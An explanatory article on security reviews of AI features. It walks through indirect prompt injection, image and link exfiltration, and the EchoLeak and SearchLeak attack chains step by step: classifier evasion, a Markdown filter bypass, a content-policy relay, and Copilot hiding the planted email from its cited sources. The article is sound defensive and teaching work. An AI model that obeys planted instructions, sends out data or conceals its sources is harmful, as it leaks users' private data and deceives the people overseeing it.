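# Security review of AI features and application security: how data leaks through the surrounding application, and who is responsible

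## What are an AI feature, a security review and application security?

An AI feature is a part of a product in which a language model reads data, writes output or chooses actions. Examples include a button that summarises an email thread and a chat window on a shop's website that can issue refunds. The surrounding application is everything in the product except the model: the interface, the servers, the data stores, the tools the model can use, the credentials those tools use, and the network.

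Application security, or AppSec, is the practice of finding, preventing and fixing security flaws in software through design review, code review and testing. An application security review applies that practice to one feature or change. An AI security assessment is a newer kind of exercise that tests how a model and the product around it behave under attack. The people who carry out the attacks, with permission, are called an AI red team, but the term covers two different jobs. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, notes that some people mean testing the model alone, for instance for bias or for whether it produces forbidden material. Van Tuyl, who leads consultants at the security firm SpecterOps, usually means an attack on the full system, because most companies build applications around a model that somebody else trained.

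### One request through a support assistant

A fictional online shop gives its support staff an assistant that reads incoming tickets, looks up orders and internal documents, can fetch web pages and send email, and shows formatted answers in the browser. This matches the typical enterprise system, which Van Tuyl describes as a chatbot in a web app that passes prompts to a model provider, often with connections to internal data, ticketing and email.

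Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, and a support worker opens the ticket and asks the assistant to draft a reply. The application server combines the developers' standing instructions, the worker's request and the ticket into the model's input. It also searches the shop's documents for relevant passages, such as the returns policy, and adds them. Adding retrieved documents to the input before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

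The model can respond with text for the worker or with a tool call, which is a structured request for the application to do something, such as look up an order or send an email. Application code, not the model, carries out the request using the application's own credentials. It then returns the result to the model, which may make more calls before it writes its answer.

| Stage | What happens | Where data can leave |
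|---|---|---|
| Browser | The worker's question travels to the server along with proof of her login | Someone who steals the login session can ask the same questions |
| Application server | It identifies the worker, loads the ticket and assembles the input | A missing permission check hands over another customer's records |
| Retrieval | It searches orders and internal documents | A search that ignores permissions returns documents the worker may not read |
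| Model | It reads the whole input and writes an answer or a tool call | The input goes to an outside company if the shop rents its model |
| Tool call | The application fetches a page or sends an email | The page's address, or the email's recipient and text, can carry private data |
| Renderer | The browser turns the answer into formatted text with links and images | Loading an image, or clicking a link, sends its address to another server |
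| Logs | The application stores inputs, outputs and tool calls | Anyone who can open the logs can read copies of everything above |

Egress is traffic that leaves a browser, a server or a sandbox (an isolated space for running code). An exfiltration route is a path by which private data reaches someone who should not have it. Some egress is easy to overlook. When an answer includes an image, for example, the browser requests the image's web address without waiting for a click. That address can contain almost any text, including a customer's name if the model put one there, and the server that receives the request can record all of it. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists this route alongside clickable links and tool calls. It also describes a subtler route, the covert channel, in which an outsider can observe whether the application called a certain tool,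 so each call or missing call leaks one bit.

### Prompt injection

Ordinary software has all of these exits too, but a language model gives outsiders a new way to reach them. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text into the assistant. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in content that the model reads for someone else. At the fictional shop, anyone who can file a ticket can attempt the indirect form, without an account on the staff system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve the application. The line can be white text on a white background or non-printing characters, but Microsoft notes that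 a plain text file is enough. When the target is an agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools, researchers often call the indirect form agent hijacking.

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both mix trusted and untrusted text. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field such as a search box, and the application pastes it into a command of its own. The standard defence is the parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before adding the user's text, so the database can never treat that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says this defence works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language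 has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

David C thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, regardless of who wrote them. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a component with legitimate access that an outsider tricks into using that access for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of such an attack and the damage it does.

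Developers wrap each part of the input in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a classifier to guess the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only from them. When they ran it on a conversation about gardening in an open model, gpt-oss-20b, the way the text sounded affected the result far more than its tags did. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85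 percent under the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text.

Ye and colleagues also found that attempts to make an agent send out private data succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 percent where their classifier measured the least confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but in a separate test they reworded injected text to keep its argument and remove the imitated style, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. The models they attacked date from 2025.

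Newer models resist prompt injection far better. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder reported, attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan they succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts. A third party made 720 attempts on Anthropic's coding agent in its automatic mode, and none worked, according to figures that Willison quotes. Within weeks, however, a researcher reported a working attack on it, as Willison (2026) describes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation. Very low success rates are still possible, but a reviewer has to plan for some injections succeeding.

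### Three conditions for theft

Whether an attacker can use an injection to steal data depends on what the application lets the model read and do. Willison calls three conditions the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. When all three are present, an attacker can supply instructions that make the model collect the data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing.

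The support assistant meets all three conditions. It can read orders, home addresses and internal documents. It also reads tickets from anybody, and web pages that anybody may have written. And it can send data out by sending email, fetching a web address, or displaying links and images. An attacker could therefore file a ticket with hidden instructions. When a support worker asks for a summary, the model follows those instructions and looks up recent orders. It then sends the data out in an email or in the address of an image, while the worker may see a good summary.

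The security group Aim Labs demonstrated the same combination in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The group used an email to plant instructions in Copilot, which then placed private data in a web address that led to the attacker's server (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to click on anything the attacker supplied. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

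Of the three conditions, Willison thinks the ability to send data out is the easiest to remove without making the product much less useful. OpenAI took that approach with Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026. It limits outbound requests but does not try to keep injected text away from the model.

### Theft and harmful content

Jailbreaking is when a user gets a model to produce something its maker has prohibited. In January 2024, according to an *Economist* article that Willison quotes, the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear when told to. The incident embarrassed DPD but exposed no one's data. Willison complains that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection tend to ignore both, because they consider a rude answer or a dangerous recipe the model vendor's problem.

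A tester can find harmful content by reading the model's output, but an attack that steals data may leave a harmless answer on the screen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer met set criteria, which always included showing no sign of the attack. Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least resistant. Attackers could see the conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

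### What each kind of review consists of

GitLab's *Application Security Review Process*, part of the software company's public handbook, lists three stages: threat modelling, in-depth code review and dynamic testing, which means testing the software while it runs. Dicken (2026), in *A Developer's Guide to Making Security Reviews Suck Less*, says that before these stages a reviewer has to learn what the team is building and how the design fits together. Threat modelling then covers what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good job. For the support assistant, the reviewer might draw the path in the table above and mark where a stranger's text enters.

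Code review checks whether the program does what the design specifies, for example whether the order lookup verifies that the worker requesting an order is allowed to see it. In a penetration test, testers attack the running application. OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes security guidance, says the test cases should cover the application's business logic and common vulnerabilities.

Each finding is then written up. In GitLab's *AppSec Review Template Process*, the write-up includes a short description, a severity from informational to critical, and steps that let someone else reproduce the problem. Findings are then triaged, which means sorting them by urgency and assigning them to the people who will fix them. Reports from outside researchers are sorted in a similar way. GitLab tells its developers that a review is a best effort and that more vulnerabilities may remain. Its AppSec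 team also has limited capacity, and since November 2023 it has prioritised only reviews in the top category.

An AI security assessment starts from a collection of known attacks. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to tailor these to the system. A test of the support assistant, for example, would try to abuse its email tool. If the application reads untrusted material, the test text should arrive the same way, in a real ticket or document, and go through the same filters as in production. Testers vary the wording, run each test several times and judge each successful attack by the harm it would do. Many assessments also test whether the model helps a user who openly asks for something harmful, which is called misuse testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests in one chapter, and malicious use of agents and prompt injection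 in another.

Repeated attempts matter because an attack that fails once can work the next time. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five hijacking tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The average success rate was 57 percent with one attempt and 80 percent with 25. VentureBeat reported a larger increase for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

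If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 86 percent of the time. The success rate after 200 attempts was still lower than this, which suggests that some scenarios resist repeated attacks while others fail quickly, so an average can hide the most vulnerable scenarios. OWASP accordingly wants testers to report success rates instead of a single pass or fail, and not to dismiss a high-impact result because it was rare.

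## Why does assessing an AI feature involve ordinary application security?

A language model only produces text, so private data moves only when other code, such as a mail function or a browser, acts on that text. Security engineers use the term "sink" for a component that acts on what it receives. Databases, page renderers and functions that fetch web addresses are sinks, and attackers abused them long before anyone connected them to a language model.

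In the fictional shop, suppose an attacker's ticket gets the model to email other customers' orders to the attacker. The model followed the wrong instructions, but the theft also required an order lookup that returned orders unrelated to the ticket and a mail function that sent whatever the model wrote. Restricting the lookup to the orders of the customer who filed the ticket would prevent the theft, because the model would have nobody else's orders to send. Restricting the mail function to that customer would not help, because that customer is the attacker. A developer can restrict the lookup without knowing how the model works, and the restriction still holds if the shop switches models or the attacker finds better wording.

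Assessing an AI feature involves ordinary application security because the last step in a data leak usually involves a sink or a missing permission check, and application security reviewers already know how to examine both.

Some leaks have no sink of this kind. If the model's input contains something the user isn't allowed to see, the output can reveal it directly. In the conference talk *Practical LLM Security*, Harang (2024), a security architect at the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a subtler case in which a filter blocks any mention of a secret project. Someone guessing names gets "no references found" for each wrong guess and a refusal for the right one, so the refusal confirms that the project exists. Harang recommends not giving the model access to the data, which is still a decision about the application.

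### Classic web flaws with a model in the path

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe eight "LLM-mediated web attacks", in which an attacker's input passes through an application that uses a language model and reaches a traditional sink. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to an existing flaw rather than creating the flaw. They based five of the attacks on earlier research or public reports and constructed the other three by analogy.

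| Classic flaw | In ordinary software | What the model changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The application pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs it | The model writes the command, so a request in plain English can become a harmful query | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | A page treats untrusted text as code, so an attacker's script runs in the victim's browser | The model writes or decodes the script, and the page runs it as part of the answer | Documented |
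| Server-side template injection | A template engine, which fills in pages on the server, evaluates untrusted text as template code | The model's answer contains template code, and the application passes it to the engine | Documented |
| Command injection | Untrusted text becomes part of an operating-system command | The model adds the attacker's command to a tool call | Documented |
| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | The application returns a record to anyone who supplies its number | The model picks the number out of a chat message and requests the record | Documented |
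| Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) | A malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended | The request plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, and the model relies on it later | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | An attacker makes a server request an address that the attacker cannot reach directly | The model passes the attacker's address to a tool that fetches it | Constructed |
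| XML external entity injection (XXE) | An XML parser follows a reference in an untrusted document and loads a local file or internal address | The model writes XML that contains the reference, and an older system parses it | Constructed |

The evidence for the documented cases varies in strength. The IDOR case comes from one researcher's account of a shop chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor typed. The numbers followed a predictable pattern and the application never checked who was asking, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and delivery details. The command-injection case has a public vulnerability record. Snyk Labs, a security research group, found the flaw in a server that let AI assistants run commands for Amazon's cloud. Such servers often run on a developer's own machine, where an outsider cannot connect to them. But an outsider can plant instructions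 in a shared code file, and if the developer's coding assistant reads the file, it may pass the attacker's command to the server. A reviewer who rated the flaw as minor because outsiders couldn't reach the server would have to reconsider that rating once a model could send it commands.

SSRF is not only a constructed example, since Harang lists it among the flaws NVIDIA had seen in deployed systems. Harang also cites a public vulnerability record for SSRF in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models. The CSRF scenario is unusual because its first step needs no prompt injection. A malicious page makes the victim's browser write a false fact, such as a payment address, into the assistant's memory. The damage comes in a later session, when the user asks where to send money.

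Many of the usual fixes work unchanged for AI features. Developers can encode the model's output before displaying it, switch off external references in the XML parser, and limit record lookups to those the current user may see. Parameterised queries are less reliable, because they give no protection if the model writes the structure of the command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend giving the model a read-only database account, limiting the tables it can query, and parsing each query before running it. They consider controls in application code the most important because these do not depend on the model's compliance, which varied widely among the seven models they tested.

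### What testers report

NVIDIA's AI red team has assessed dozens of applications. In *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (October 2025), the team names three findings as the most significant.

The first is running code written by the model without proper isolation. Developers may first let the model write code that draws a chart, then extend the feature to calculations or database queries. An attacker who can inject a prompt can then run commands on the server. NVIDIA advises developers to map the model's answer to one of a fixed set of permitted functions or, if they must run the code, to run it in a sandbox.

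The second problem is insecure permissions on the documents that the model retrieves. Often the application has copied the documents using an account that can read too much, and the copy does not preserve the original restrictions. Write access can also be too broad. For example, if the assistant searches a user's email, anyone who can email that user can supply text to the model.

The third finding is that applications display the model's answers with working links and images, which can carry data to an attacker's server. The researcher Johann Rehberger published this technique in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team was still finding applications vulnerable to it more than two years later.

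All three faults are in the surrounding application, but they depend on the model to different degrees. An attacker typically needs prompt injection to exploit the first and third. With the second, where the retrieval system ignores read permissions, an employee only has to ask a question. NVIDIA published no counts with the ranking, and the mix of products its team sees probably influences the order. Harang acknowledged in 2024 that RAG applications were over-represented in the team's experience because they were so common.

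Harang summed up that experience as "The problems are the same, the attack surface is (somewhat) new". In one case from the talk, an application checked that the user's question was on topic, then let a model write a limited form of Python to analyse a table of data. A tester wrote a layered prompt that passed the topic check, steered the step that wrote the code, and then escaped from the restricted Python to run commands on the machine. Passing the topic check required knowledge of how models respond to text, but escaping the restrictions was ordinary exploitation. The application also returned its intermediate results to the user, which helped the tester see how each stage had responded. The immediate response was to block the release, and the longer-term fix was to run the code in a short-lived sandbox with no external network.

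Van Tuyl said in an April 2026 interview that SpecterOps mostly finds old mistakes rather than novel AI failures. Companies want quick results, so they connect an assistant to everything and stop limiting each account to the access it needs. Van Tuyl's main example is the breach of Salesloft's Drift chatbot. The attackers broke into one environment, stole credentials, and obtained OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another on a customer's behalf. They used the tokens to reach other systems and sensitive data. Van Tuyl says the breach did not begin with an AI-specific exploit, so testing the chatbot's answers would not have revealed the problem. This is the judgement of one consultant whose firm sells such tests, but it agrees with NVIDIA's experience.

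*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, apps and features made up 45 percent of the products, models 24 percent, plugins 16 percent and copilots 15 percent. About three-quarters of these products were therefore software built around a model.

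In one operation, the Microsoft team found a server-side request forgery in an AI service that processed video. The service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video and audio. The testers scanned the services behind the application, uploaded a crafted video file, and watched for a reply containing details of internal resources. FFmpeg made the forbidden request while handling the file, so the attack didn't require manipulating a model. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources. A team that tested only the model would have missed this flaw, which any reviewer of an ordinary video site would look for.

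Another operation combined both kinds of weakness. The testers used prompts in a language with little training data to find the names of internal Python functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and the script sent out private user data when it ran. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks that work on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's databases, filters and cloud resources will probably miss important flaws.

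Weiss and colleagues developed an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. These services sent each answer in encrypted pieces as the model produced it, and the size of the pieces revealed the length of each token. An eavesdropper could use the lengths to reconstruct much of the answer. The attack exploited no weakness in the model, and the remedy was to change how the service transmitted data.

Only one of the report's five case studies is a conventional security flaw, so the report does not show that old flaws outnumber new ones. The other four concern an image that got a model to produce illegal content, an automated scam, a chatbot's replies to a distressed user, and gender bias in generated pictures. The abstract for the same team's BlueHat India talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), goes further and gives traditional security failures "top billing".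 Its examples are credentials left in Copilot's source code and a jailbreak that led to code execution.

### Counting the findings

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful count in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They began with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays researchers to find flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in them. Five security researchers independently judged whether each attack needed a language model to do something, such as write code or choose a tool, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

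Of the 2,888 vulnerabilities, 2,772 had nothing to do with language models. Another 75 were in software related to language models, but an attacker could exploit them without using the model. Only 41, or 1.4 percent of the total, had to be exploited through the model. The proportion was similar in an earlier dataset, at 11 out of 1,229.

Even these 41 attacks ended in familiar application security problems. In 20, the application ran code or an expression that the model had written, and in seven it ran a database query. Another seven involved a privileged action through a tool. In four, the application displayed the model's output unsafely, and in the last three it mishandled the output while parsing it or passing it on.

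However, the sample is biased towards this result. Public databases mostly record flaws in software that many people install, and such flaws usually have a patch. A private support assistant with an overly powerful email tool would never appear in them. The 1.4 percent figure therefore applies to open-source AI software, not to the typical company's AI feature.

In August 2026, OWASP published a revised list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. For the first time, it tested its community's opinions against real incidents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 contained enough information to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for the rest.

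Prompt injection kept first place because of the vote. On incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, but the count would also be low if prompt injection were rare. Another possible explanation is that the data come from vulnerability records, which describe faults in particular pieces of software, and prompt injection often has no single faulty line. Improper output handling, the category closest to the classic sinks, fell from fifth place to tenth. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third.

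Penetration tests of companies' own products suggest the opposite. Prompt injection accounts for 37.6 percent of findings in applications that use language models, according to 2026 data from the testing firm Cobalt. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* puts insecure output handling at 10.2 percent, disclosure of sensitive information at 6.2 percent and excessive agency at 4 percent. BreachLock, another testing firm, reported in 2026 that every AI application it tested had at least one flaw from OWASP's list, but that only 28 percent had prompt injection. The firms' figures for prompt injection are not comparable because Cobalt counted findings and BreachLock counted applications.

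Both firms tested paying clients and used categories designed for language models. A tester who makes an assistant leak data through an image could record the finding as prompt injection, which describes how the attack got in, or as insecure output handling, which describes how the data got out. The label is therefore a poor guide to which team has to fix the problem. Cobalt describes the risk as additive, because a web application with a language model can still have SQL injection as well as prompt injection.

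Figures on severity have the same limits. CyberCX, an Australian security company, found severe problems in half of its AI penetration tests in 2025. Shadow AI Watch's summary of the company's report puts the rate for ordinary web applications at 26 percent. One recurring fault was that applications relied on the model to keep track of who the user was and what that user could see. With the right prompts, CyberCX's testers could make the model get both wrong. This is both a failure of model behaviour and a missing access check, so any count that assigns each finding to a single category will misdescribe it.

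### How new is the problem?

In *Microsoft SDL* (February 2026), a post introducing changes to its secure development process, Microsoft also argues that AI security differs in kind because AI systems collapse the trust boundaries on which older threat models depend. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as a public web form and a payroll database, and where the application should check that data. In an AI feature, the user's question, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results all end up in the same model input. Even if a document is labelled confidential, nothing guarantees that the label will stay attached to its contents in the model's answer.

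Microsoft also points to attacks that leave the application code unchanged. If someone poisons the training data of a model that checks identities, the model might accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as proof of identity. A reviewer could read all of the login system's code without finding a fault. The post argues this without test results, but a review that looks only at sinks would miss such an attack.

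David C objects to the comparison with SQL injection only because it raises hope of a complete fix. Blocking known attack phrases is not a complete fix, because an attacker can endlessly reword the same request. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls what the model reads also has direct access to its tools. A company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the task without a language model.

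Yet David C favours deterministic controls, which block an action whatever the model outputs and are familiar in application security. One rule, from a public discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. At the fictional shop, an assistant reading a ticket could then do only what the customer who filed it could do. OWASP's 2026 list gives similar advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

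*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matched OWASP's 2025 list of AI risks to the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Nine of the ten risks, all but misinformation, had at least one match. This overlap can make AI security and application security look closer than they are, because two problems that share a catalogue entry can still need different fixes. Some of the matches are very broad, such as "exposure of sensitive information", and one of the entries for prompt injection describes a weakness specific to language models.

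Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that the fixes do differ. They gave their vulnerabilities to AI repair agents in 20 combinations of agent and model, including GPT-5.2-Codex. In 16 of the combinations, the agent repaired none of the cases in at least one of three categories: database queries, tool actions and displayed output. Each category has only four to seven cases, so a score of zero is less significant than it sounds, and newer models may do better. The way the patches failed is more informative. On average, 72.3 percent of them passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both, which means they left the vulnerability open or broke the feature. A patch could, for example, block a dangerous query by stopping the feature from answering questions at all.

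In ordinary code, a reviewer can often trace a visitor's text from the form where it enters to the database command where it ends up. The reviewer can't trace text through a model this way, because anything in the model's input can affect anything in its output. Harang therefore tells developers to treat all model output as if an attacker had written it, and to build the components that receive it as if they were exposed to the open internet.

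An ordinary review could easily approve the order lookup at the fictional shop. Support workers need to see every customer's orders, the application checks that the person asking is a support worker, and the code works as designed. The lookup becomes dangerous because instructions in a stranger's ticket can now control it while it runs with the worker's permissions. Limiting the lookup to the customer on the ticket is a routine change, but the reviewer has to understand prompt injection to see why it is needed.

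## How does data leave through the page that displays the answer?

Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. The chat page converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser displays it. If the HTML includes something stored elsewhere, such as an image, the browser fetches it. An attacker who influences the answer can therefore influence which requests the browser sends and where they go.

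### Images

Suppose a ticket at the fictional shop contains hidden instructions, and a support worker asks the assistant to summarise it. If the injection works, the data leaves in five steps:

1. The model writes a summary and adds an image. The image's web address starts with the attacker's domain and continues with a customer's name and street.
2. The chat page converts the answer into HTML, and the image becomes an element with that address.
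3. The browser requests the full address from the attacker's server so that it can display the picture.
4. The server writes the request to its log, as web servers normally do. The log now contains the name and street.
5. The server returns a transparent picture or nothing at all. The worker sees the summary, perhaps with a broken-image icon below it.

The stolen text can go in the path of an image's address (the part after the domain) or in the query string (the part after a question mark, which normally holds things like search terms). An address can be thousands of characters long and an answer can contain several images, so the attacker can take much more than a name. The attacker needs no malware on the worker's computer. A tester would have to watch the browser's outgoing requests to notice the theft.

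### Links and previews

A clickable link can carry the same data in its address, but nothing leaves until somebody clicks. Getting someone to click may not be hard, because a link's visible text doesn't have to match its destination. The model could label a link "returns policy" and put a customer's order history in the address. Clicking also takes the worker to a page the attacker controls, which could imitate the shop's login form.

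In a chat program, a link can leak data without anyone clicking it. Many of these programs fetch the page behind a posted link to build a preview with a title and a picture. If an assistant posts its answers in a team's chat channel, a link with private data in its address may send that data to the attacker's server as soon as the message appears. The request may come from the chat company's servers or a user's device, depending on the program, but the restrictions that a website places on its own pages don't apply in either case. A reviewer therefore has to find out everywhere the assistant's answers will appear, and developers may need to switch off previews for its messages.

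Some assistants can also write a complete web page and run it inside the chat window, for example so that the user can try out a form. The page can contain JavaScript, code that runs in the browser and can send requests in many more ways than an image can. Developers usually put the page in a sandboxed frame, an embedded page that the browser separates from the surrounding site's cookies and stored data. The frame can still contact outside servers, so developers have to restrict its network access as well.

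### Content security policies and relays

A content security policy can stop an image request before it leaves the browser. The website sends the policy with the page, and the policy's image rule lists the hosts from which the page may load images. The browser doesn't request images from any other host, so the attacker's server receives nothing, however persuasive the injected text was. The browser also checks redirects against the list, so a permitted host can't redirect the request to an unlisted one. Developers can also have the browser report blocked requests, which gives the security team some warning of an attack.

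The image rule does not cover ordinary links, so a worker who clicks one still sends the link's address, and any data in it, to whoever owns the domain. The rule also governs only the browser's requests, so a permitted host can act as a relay. If the browser sends that host a request containing a second address, and the host's server fetches that address, the data reaches a destination that the browser would have blocked.

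Relays are easy to create by accident because many features fetch an address that a user supplies. A search engine may fetch a picture to find similar ones, and a chat service may fetch a page to preview it. A relay attack is a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF) that sends data out instead of reaching into a product's own network.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack Aim Labs developed against Microsoft 365 Copilot, arrived by email and chained several flaws. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Aim Labs' working attack and private report to January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing the problem on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders could not use Copilot, but they could email the employee.

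Microsoft had a classifier meant to detect injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs evaded it with an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, an assistant or Copilot. Aim Labs says such classifiers are hard to train because there are few good collections of real examples. A company's AI security specialists would normally be responsible for this classifier.

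The email also had to come up in Copilot's search, which adds only material that seems relevant to the user's question. Such search systems often convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs sent a long one with sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. The employee only had to ask Copilot about one of those subjects, without opening the email.

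Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions in it directed the model to choose the most sensitive information in its input. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation gained control over data from inside it. Reddy and Gujral count the retrieval step as a failure of least privilege, the rule that each component should have only the access it needs. Responsibility for this control is split between AI security specialists, who test whether planted documents can steer the model, and application security reviewers, who decide whose documents may be combined.

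Copilot then had to put the data into a web address that the page would display. Its output filter removed links to outside websites, but only those in the common Markdown form, where the address comes immediately after the link's text. Markdown also has a reference form, where the address appears elsewhere in the answer beside a matching label. The filter missed this form, and the page turned it into a working link. Checking that a filter and a page interpret text in the same way is ordinary application security work.

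At this point Aim Labs had an attack that needed one click. The reference form also worked for images, which load automatically, so switching to an image removed the need for a click. The content security policy then blocked the request because the attacker's domain was not on the list of permitted image hosts.

Aim Labs published that list, which has 29 distinct entries. Eleven of them contain a wildcard that covers every subdomain, and 14 appear twice, which suggests nobody had cleaned up the list recently. The researchers searched the permitted hosts for a relay. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites and documents, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a function in Teams that fetched outside addresses without an invitation. Reddy and Gujral describe it as a preview service.

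The final attack therefore made the browser request an image from Teams, which the policy permitted. Teams then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. Copilot's application security reviewers would normally own the allowlist, and Teams reviewers would own the function that fetched addresses. Someone testing how Copilot's model responds to hostile text would have had little reason to examine either.

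The email also told its supposed recipient not to mention it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer. Reddy and Gujral classify this as a failure of logging and monitoring, which application security and operations staff usually handle. To fix this, the application could list every document it retrieved, so that the model can't leave any out.

Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content. That removes ready-made addresses, but a model can also build one from a plain-language description, so the application still has to check the model's answer.

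### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis found another attack chain that ended in an image request. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The vulnerability is CVE-2026-42824.

The SearchLeak attack began with a link to Copilot's search page on a Microsoft website. The link could include a search term, which Copilot treated as instructions, so an attacker could put a whole prompt there and send the link to an employee. When the employee clicked it, Copilot immediately ran the prompt with the employee's access to company data. Filters that look for suspicious domains were unlikely to stop the link because the domain belonged to Microsoft.

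At this step, nothing made the page pause before running text that the employee had not typed. It could have put the text in the search box and waited for the employee to press Enter. The flaw resembles cross-site request forgery, so application security would normally be responsible for it. Better resistance to instructions injected through documents might not have helped, because the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the employee's own request.

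The prompt instructed Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. To guard against dangerous HTML, Microsoft had Copilot wrap its finished output in a code block, which makes the browser show HTML as plain text. But the page displayed the answer piece by piece as the model wrote it, and added the code block only at the end. By then the browser had already requested the image, which sent out the title as part of the address. Varonis calls this a race condition, meaning the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. Application security reviewers would normally be responsible for making the HTML safe to display.

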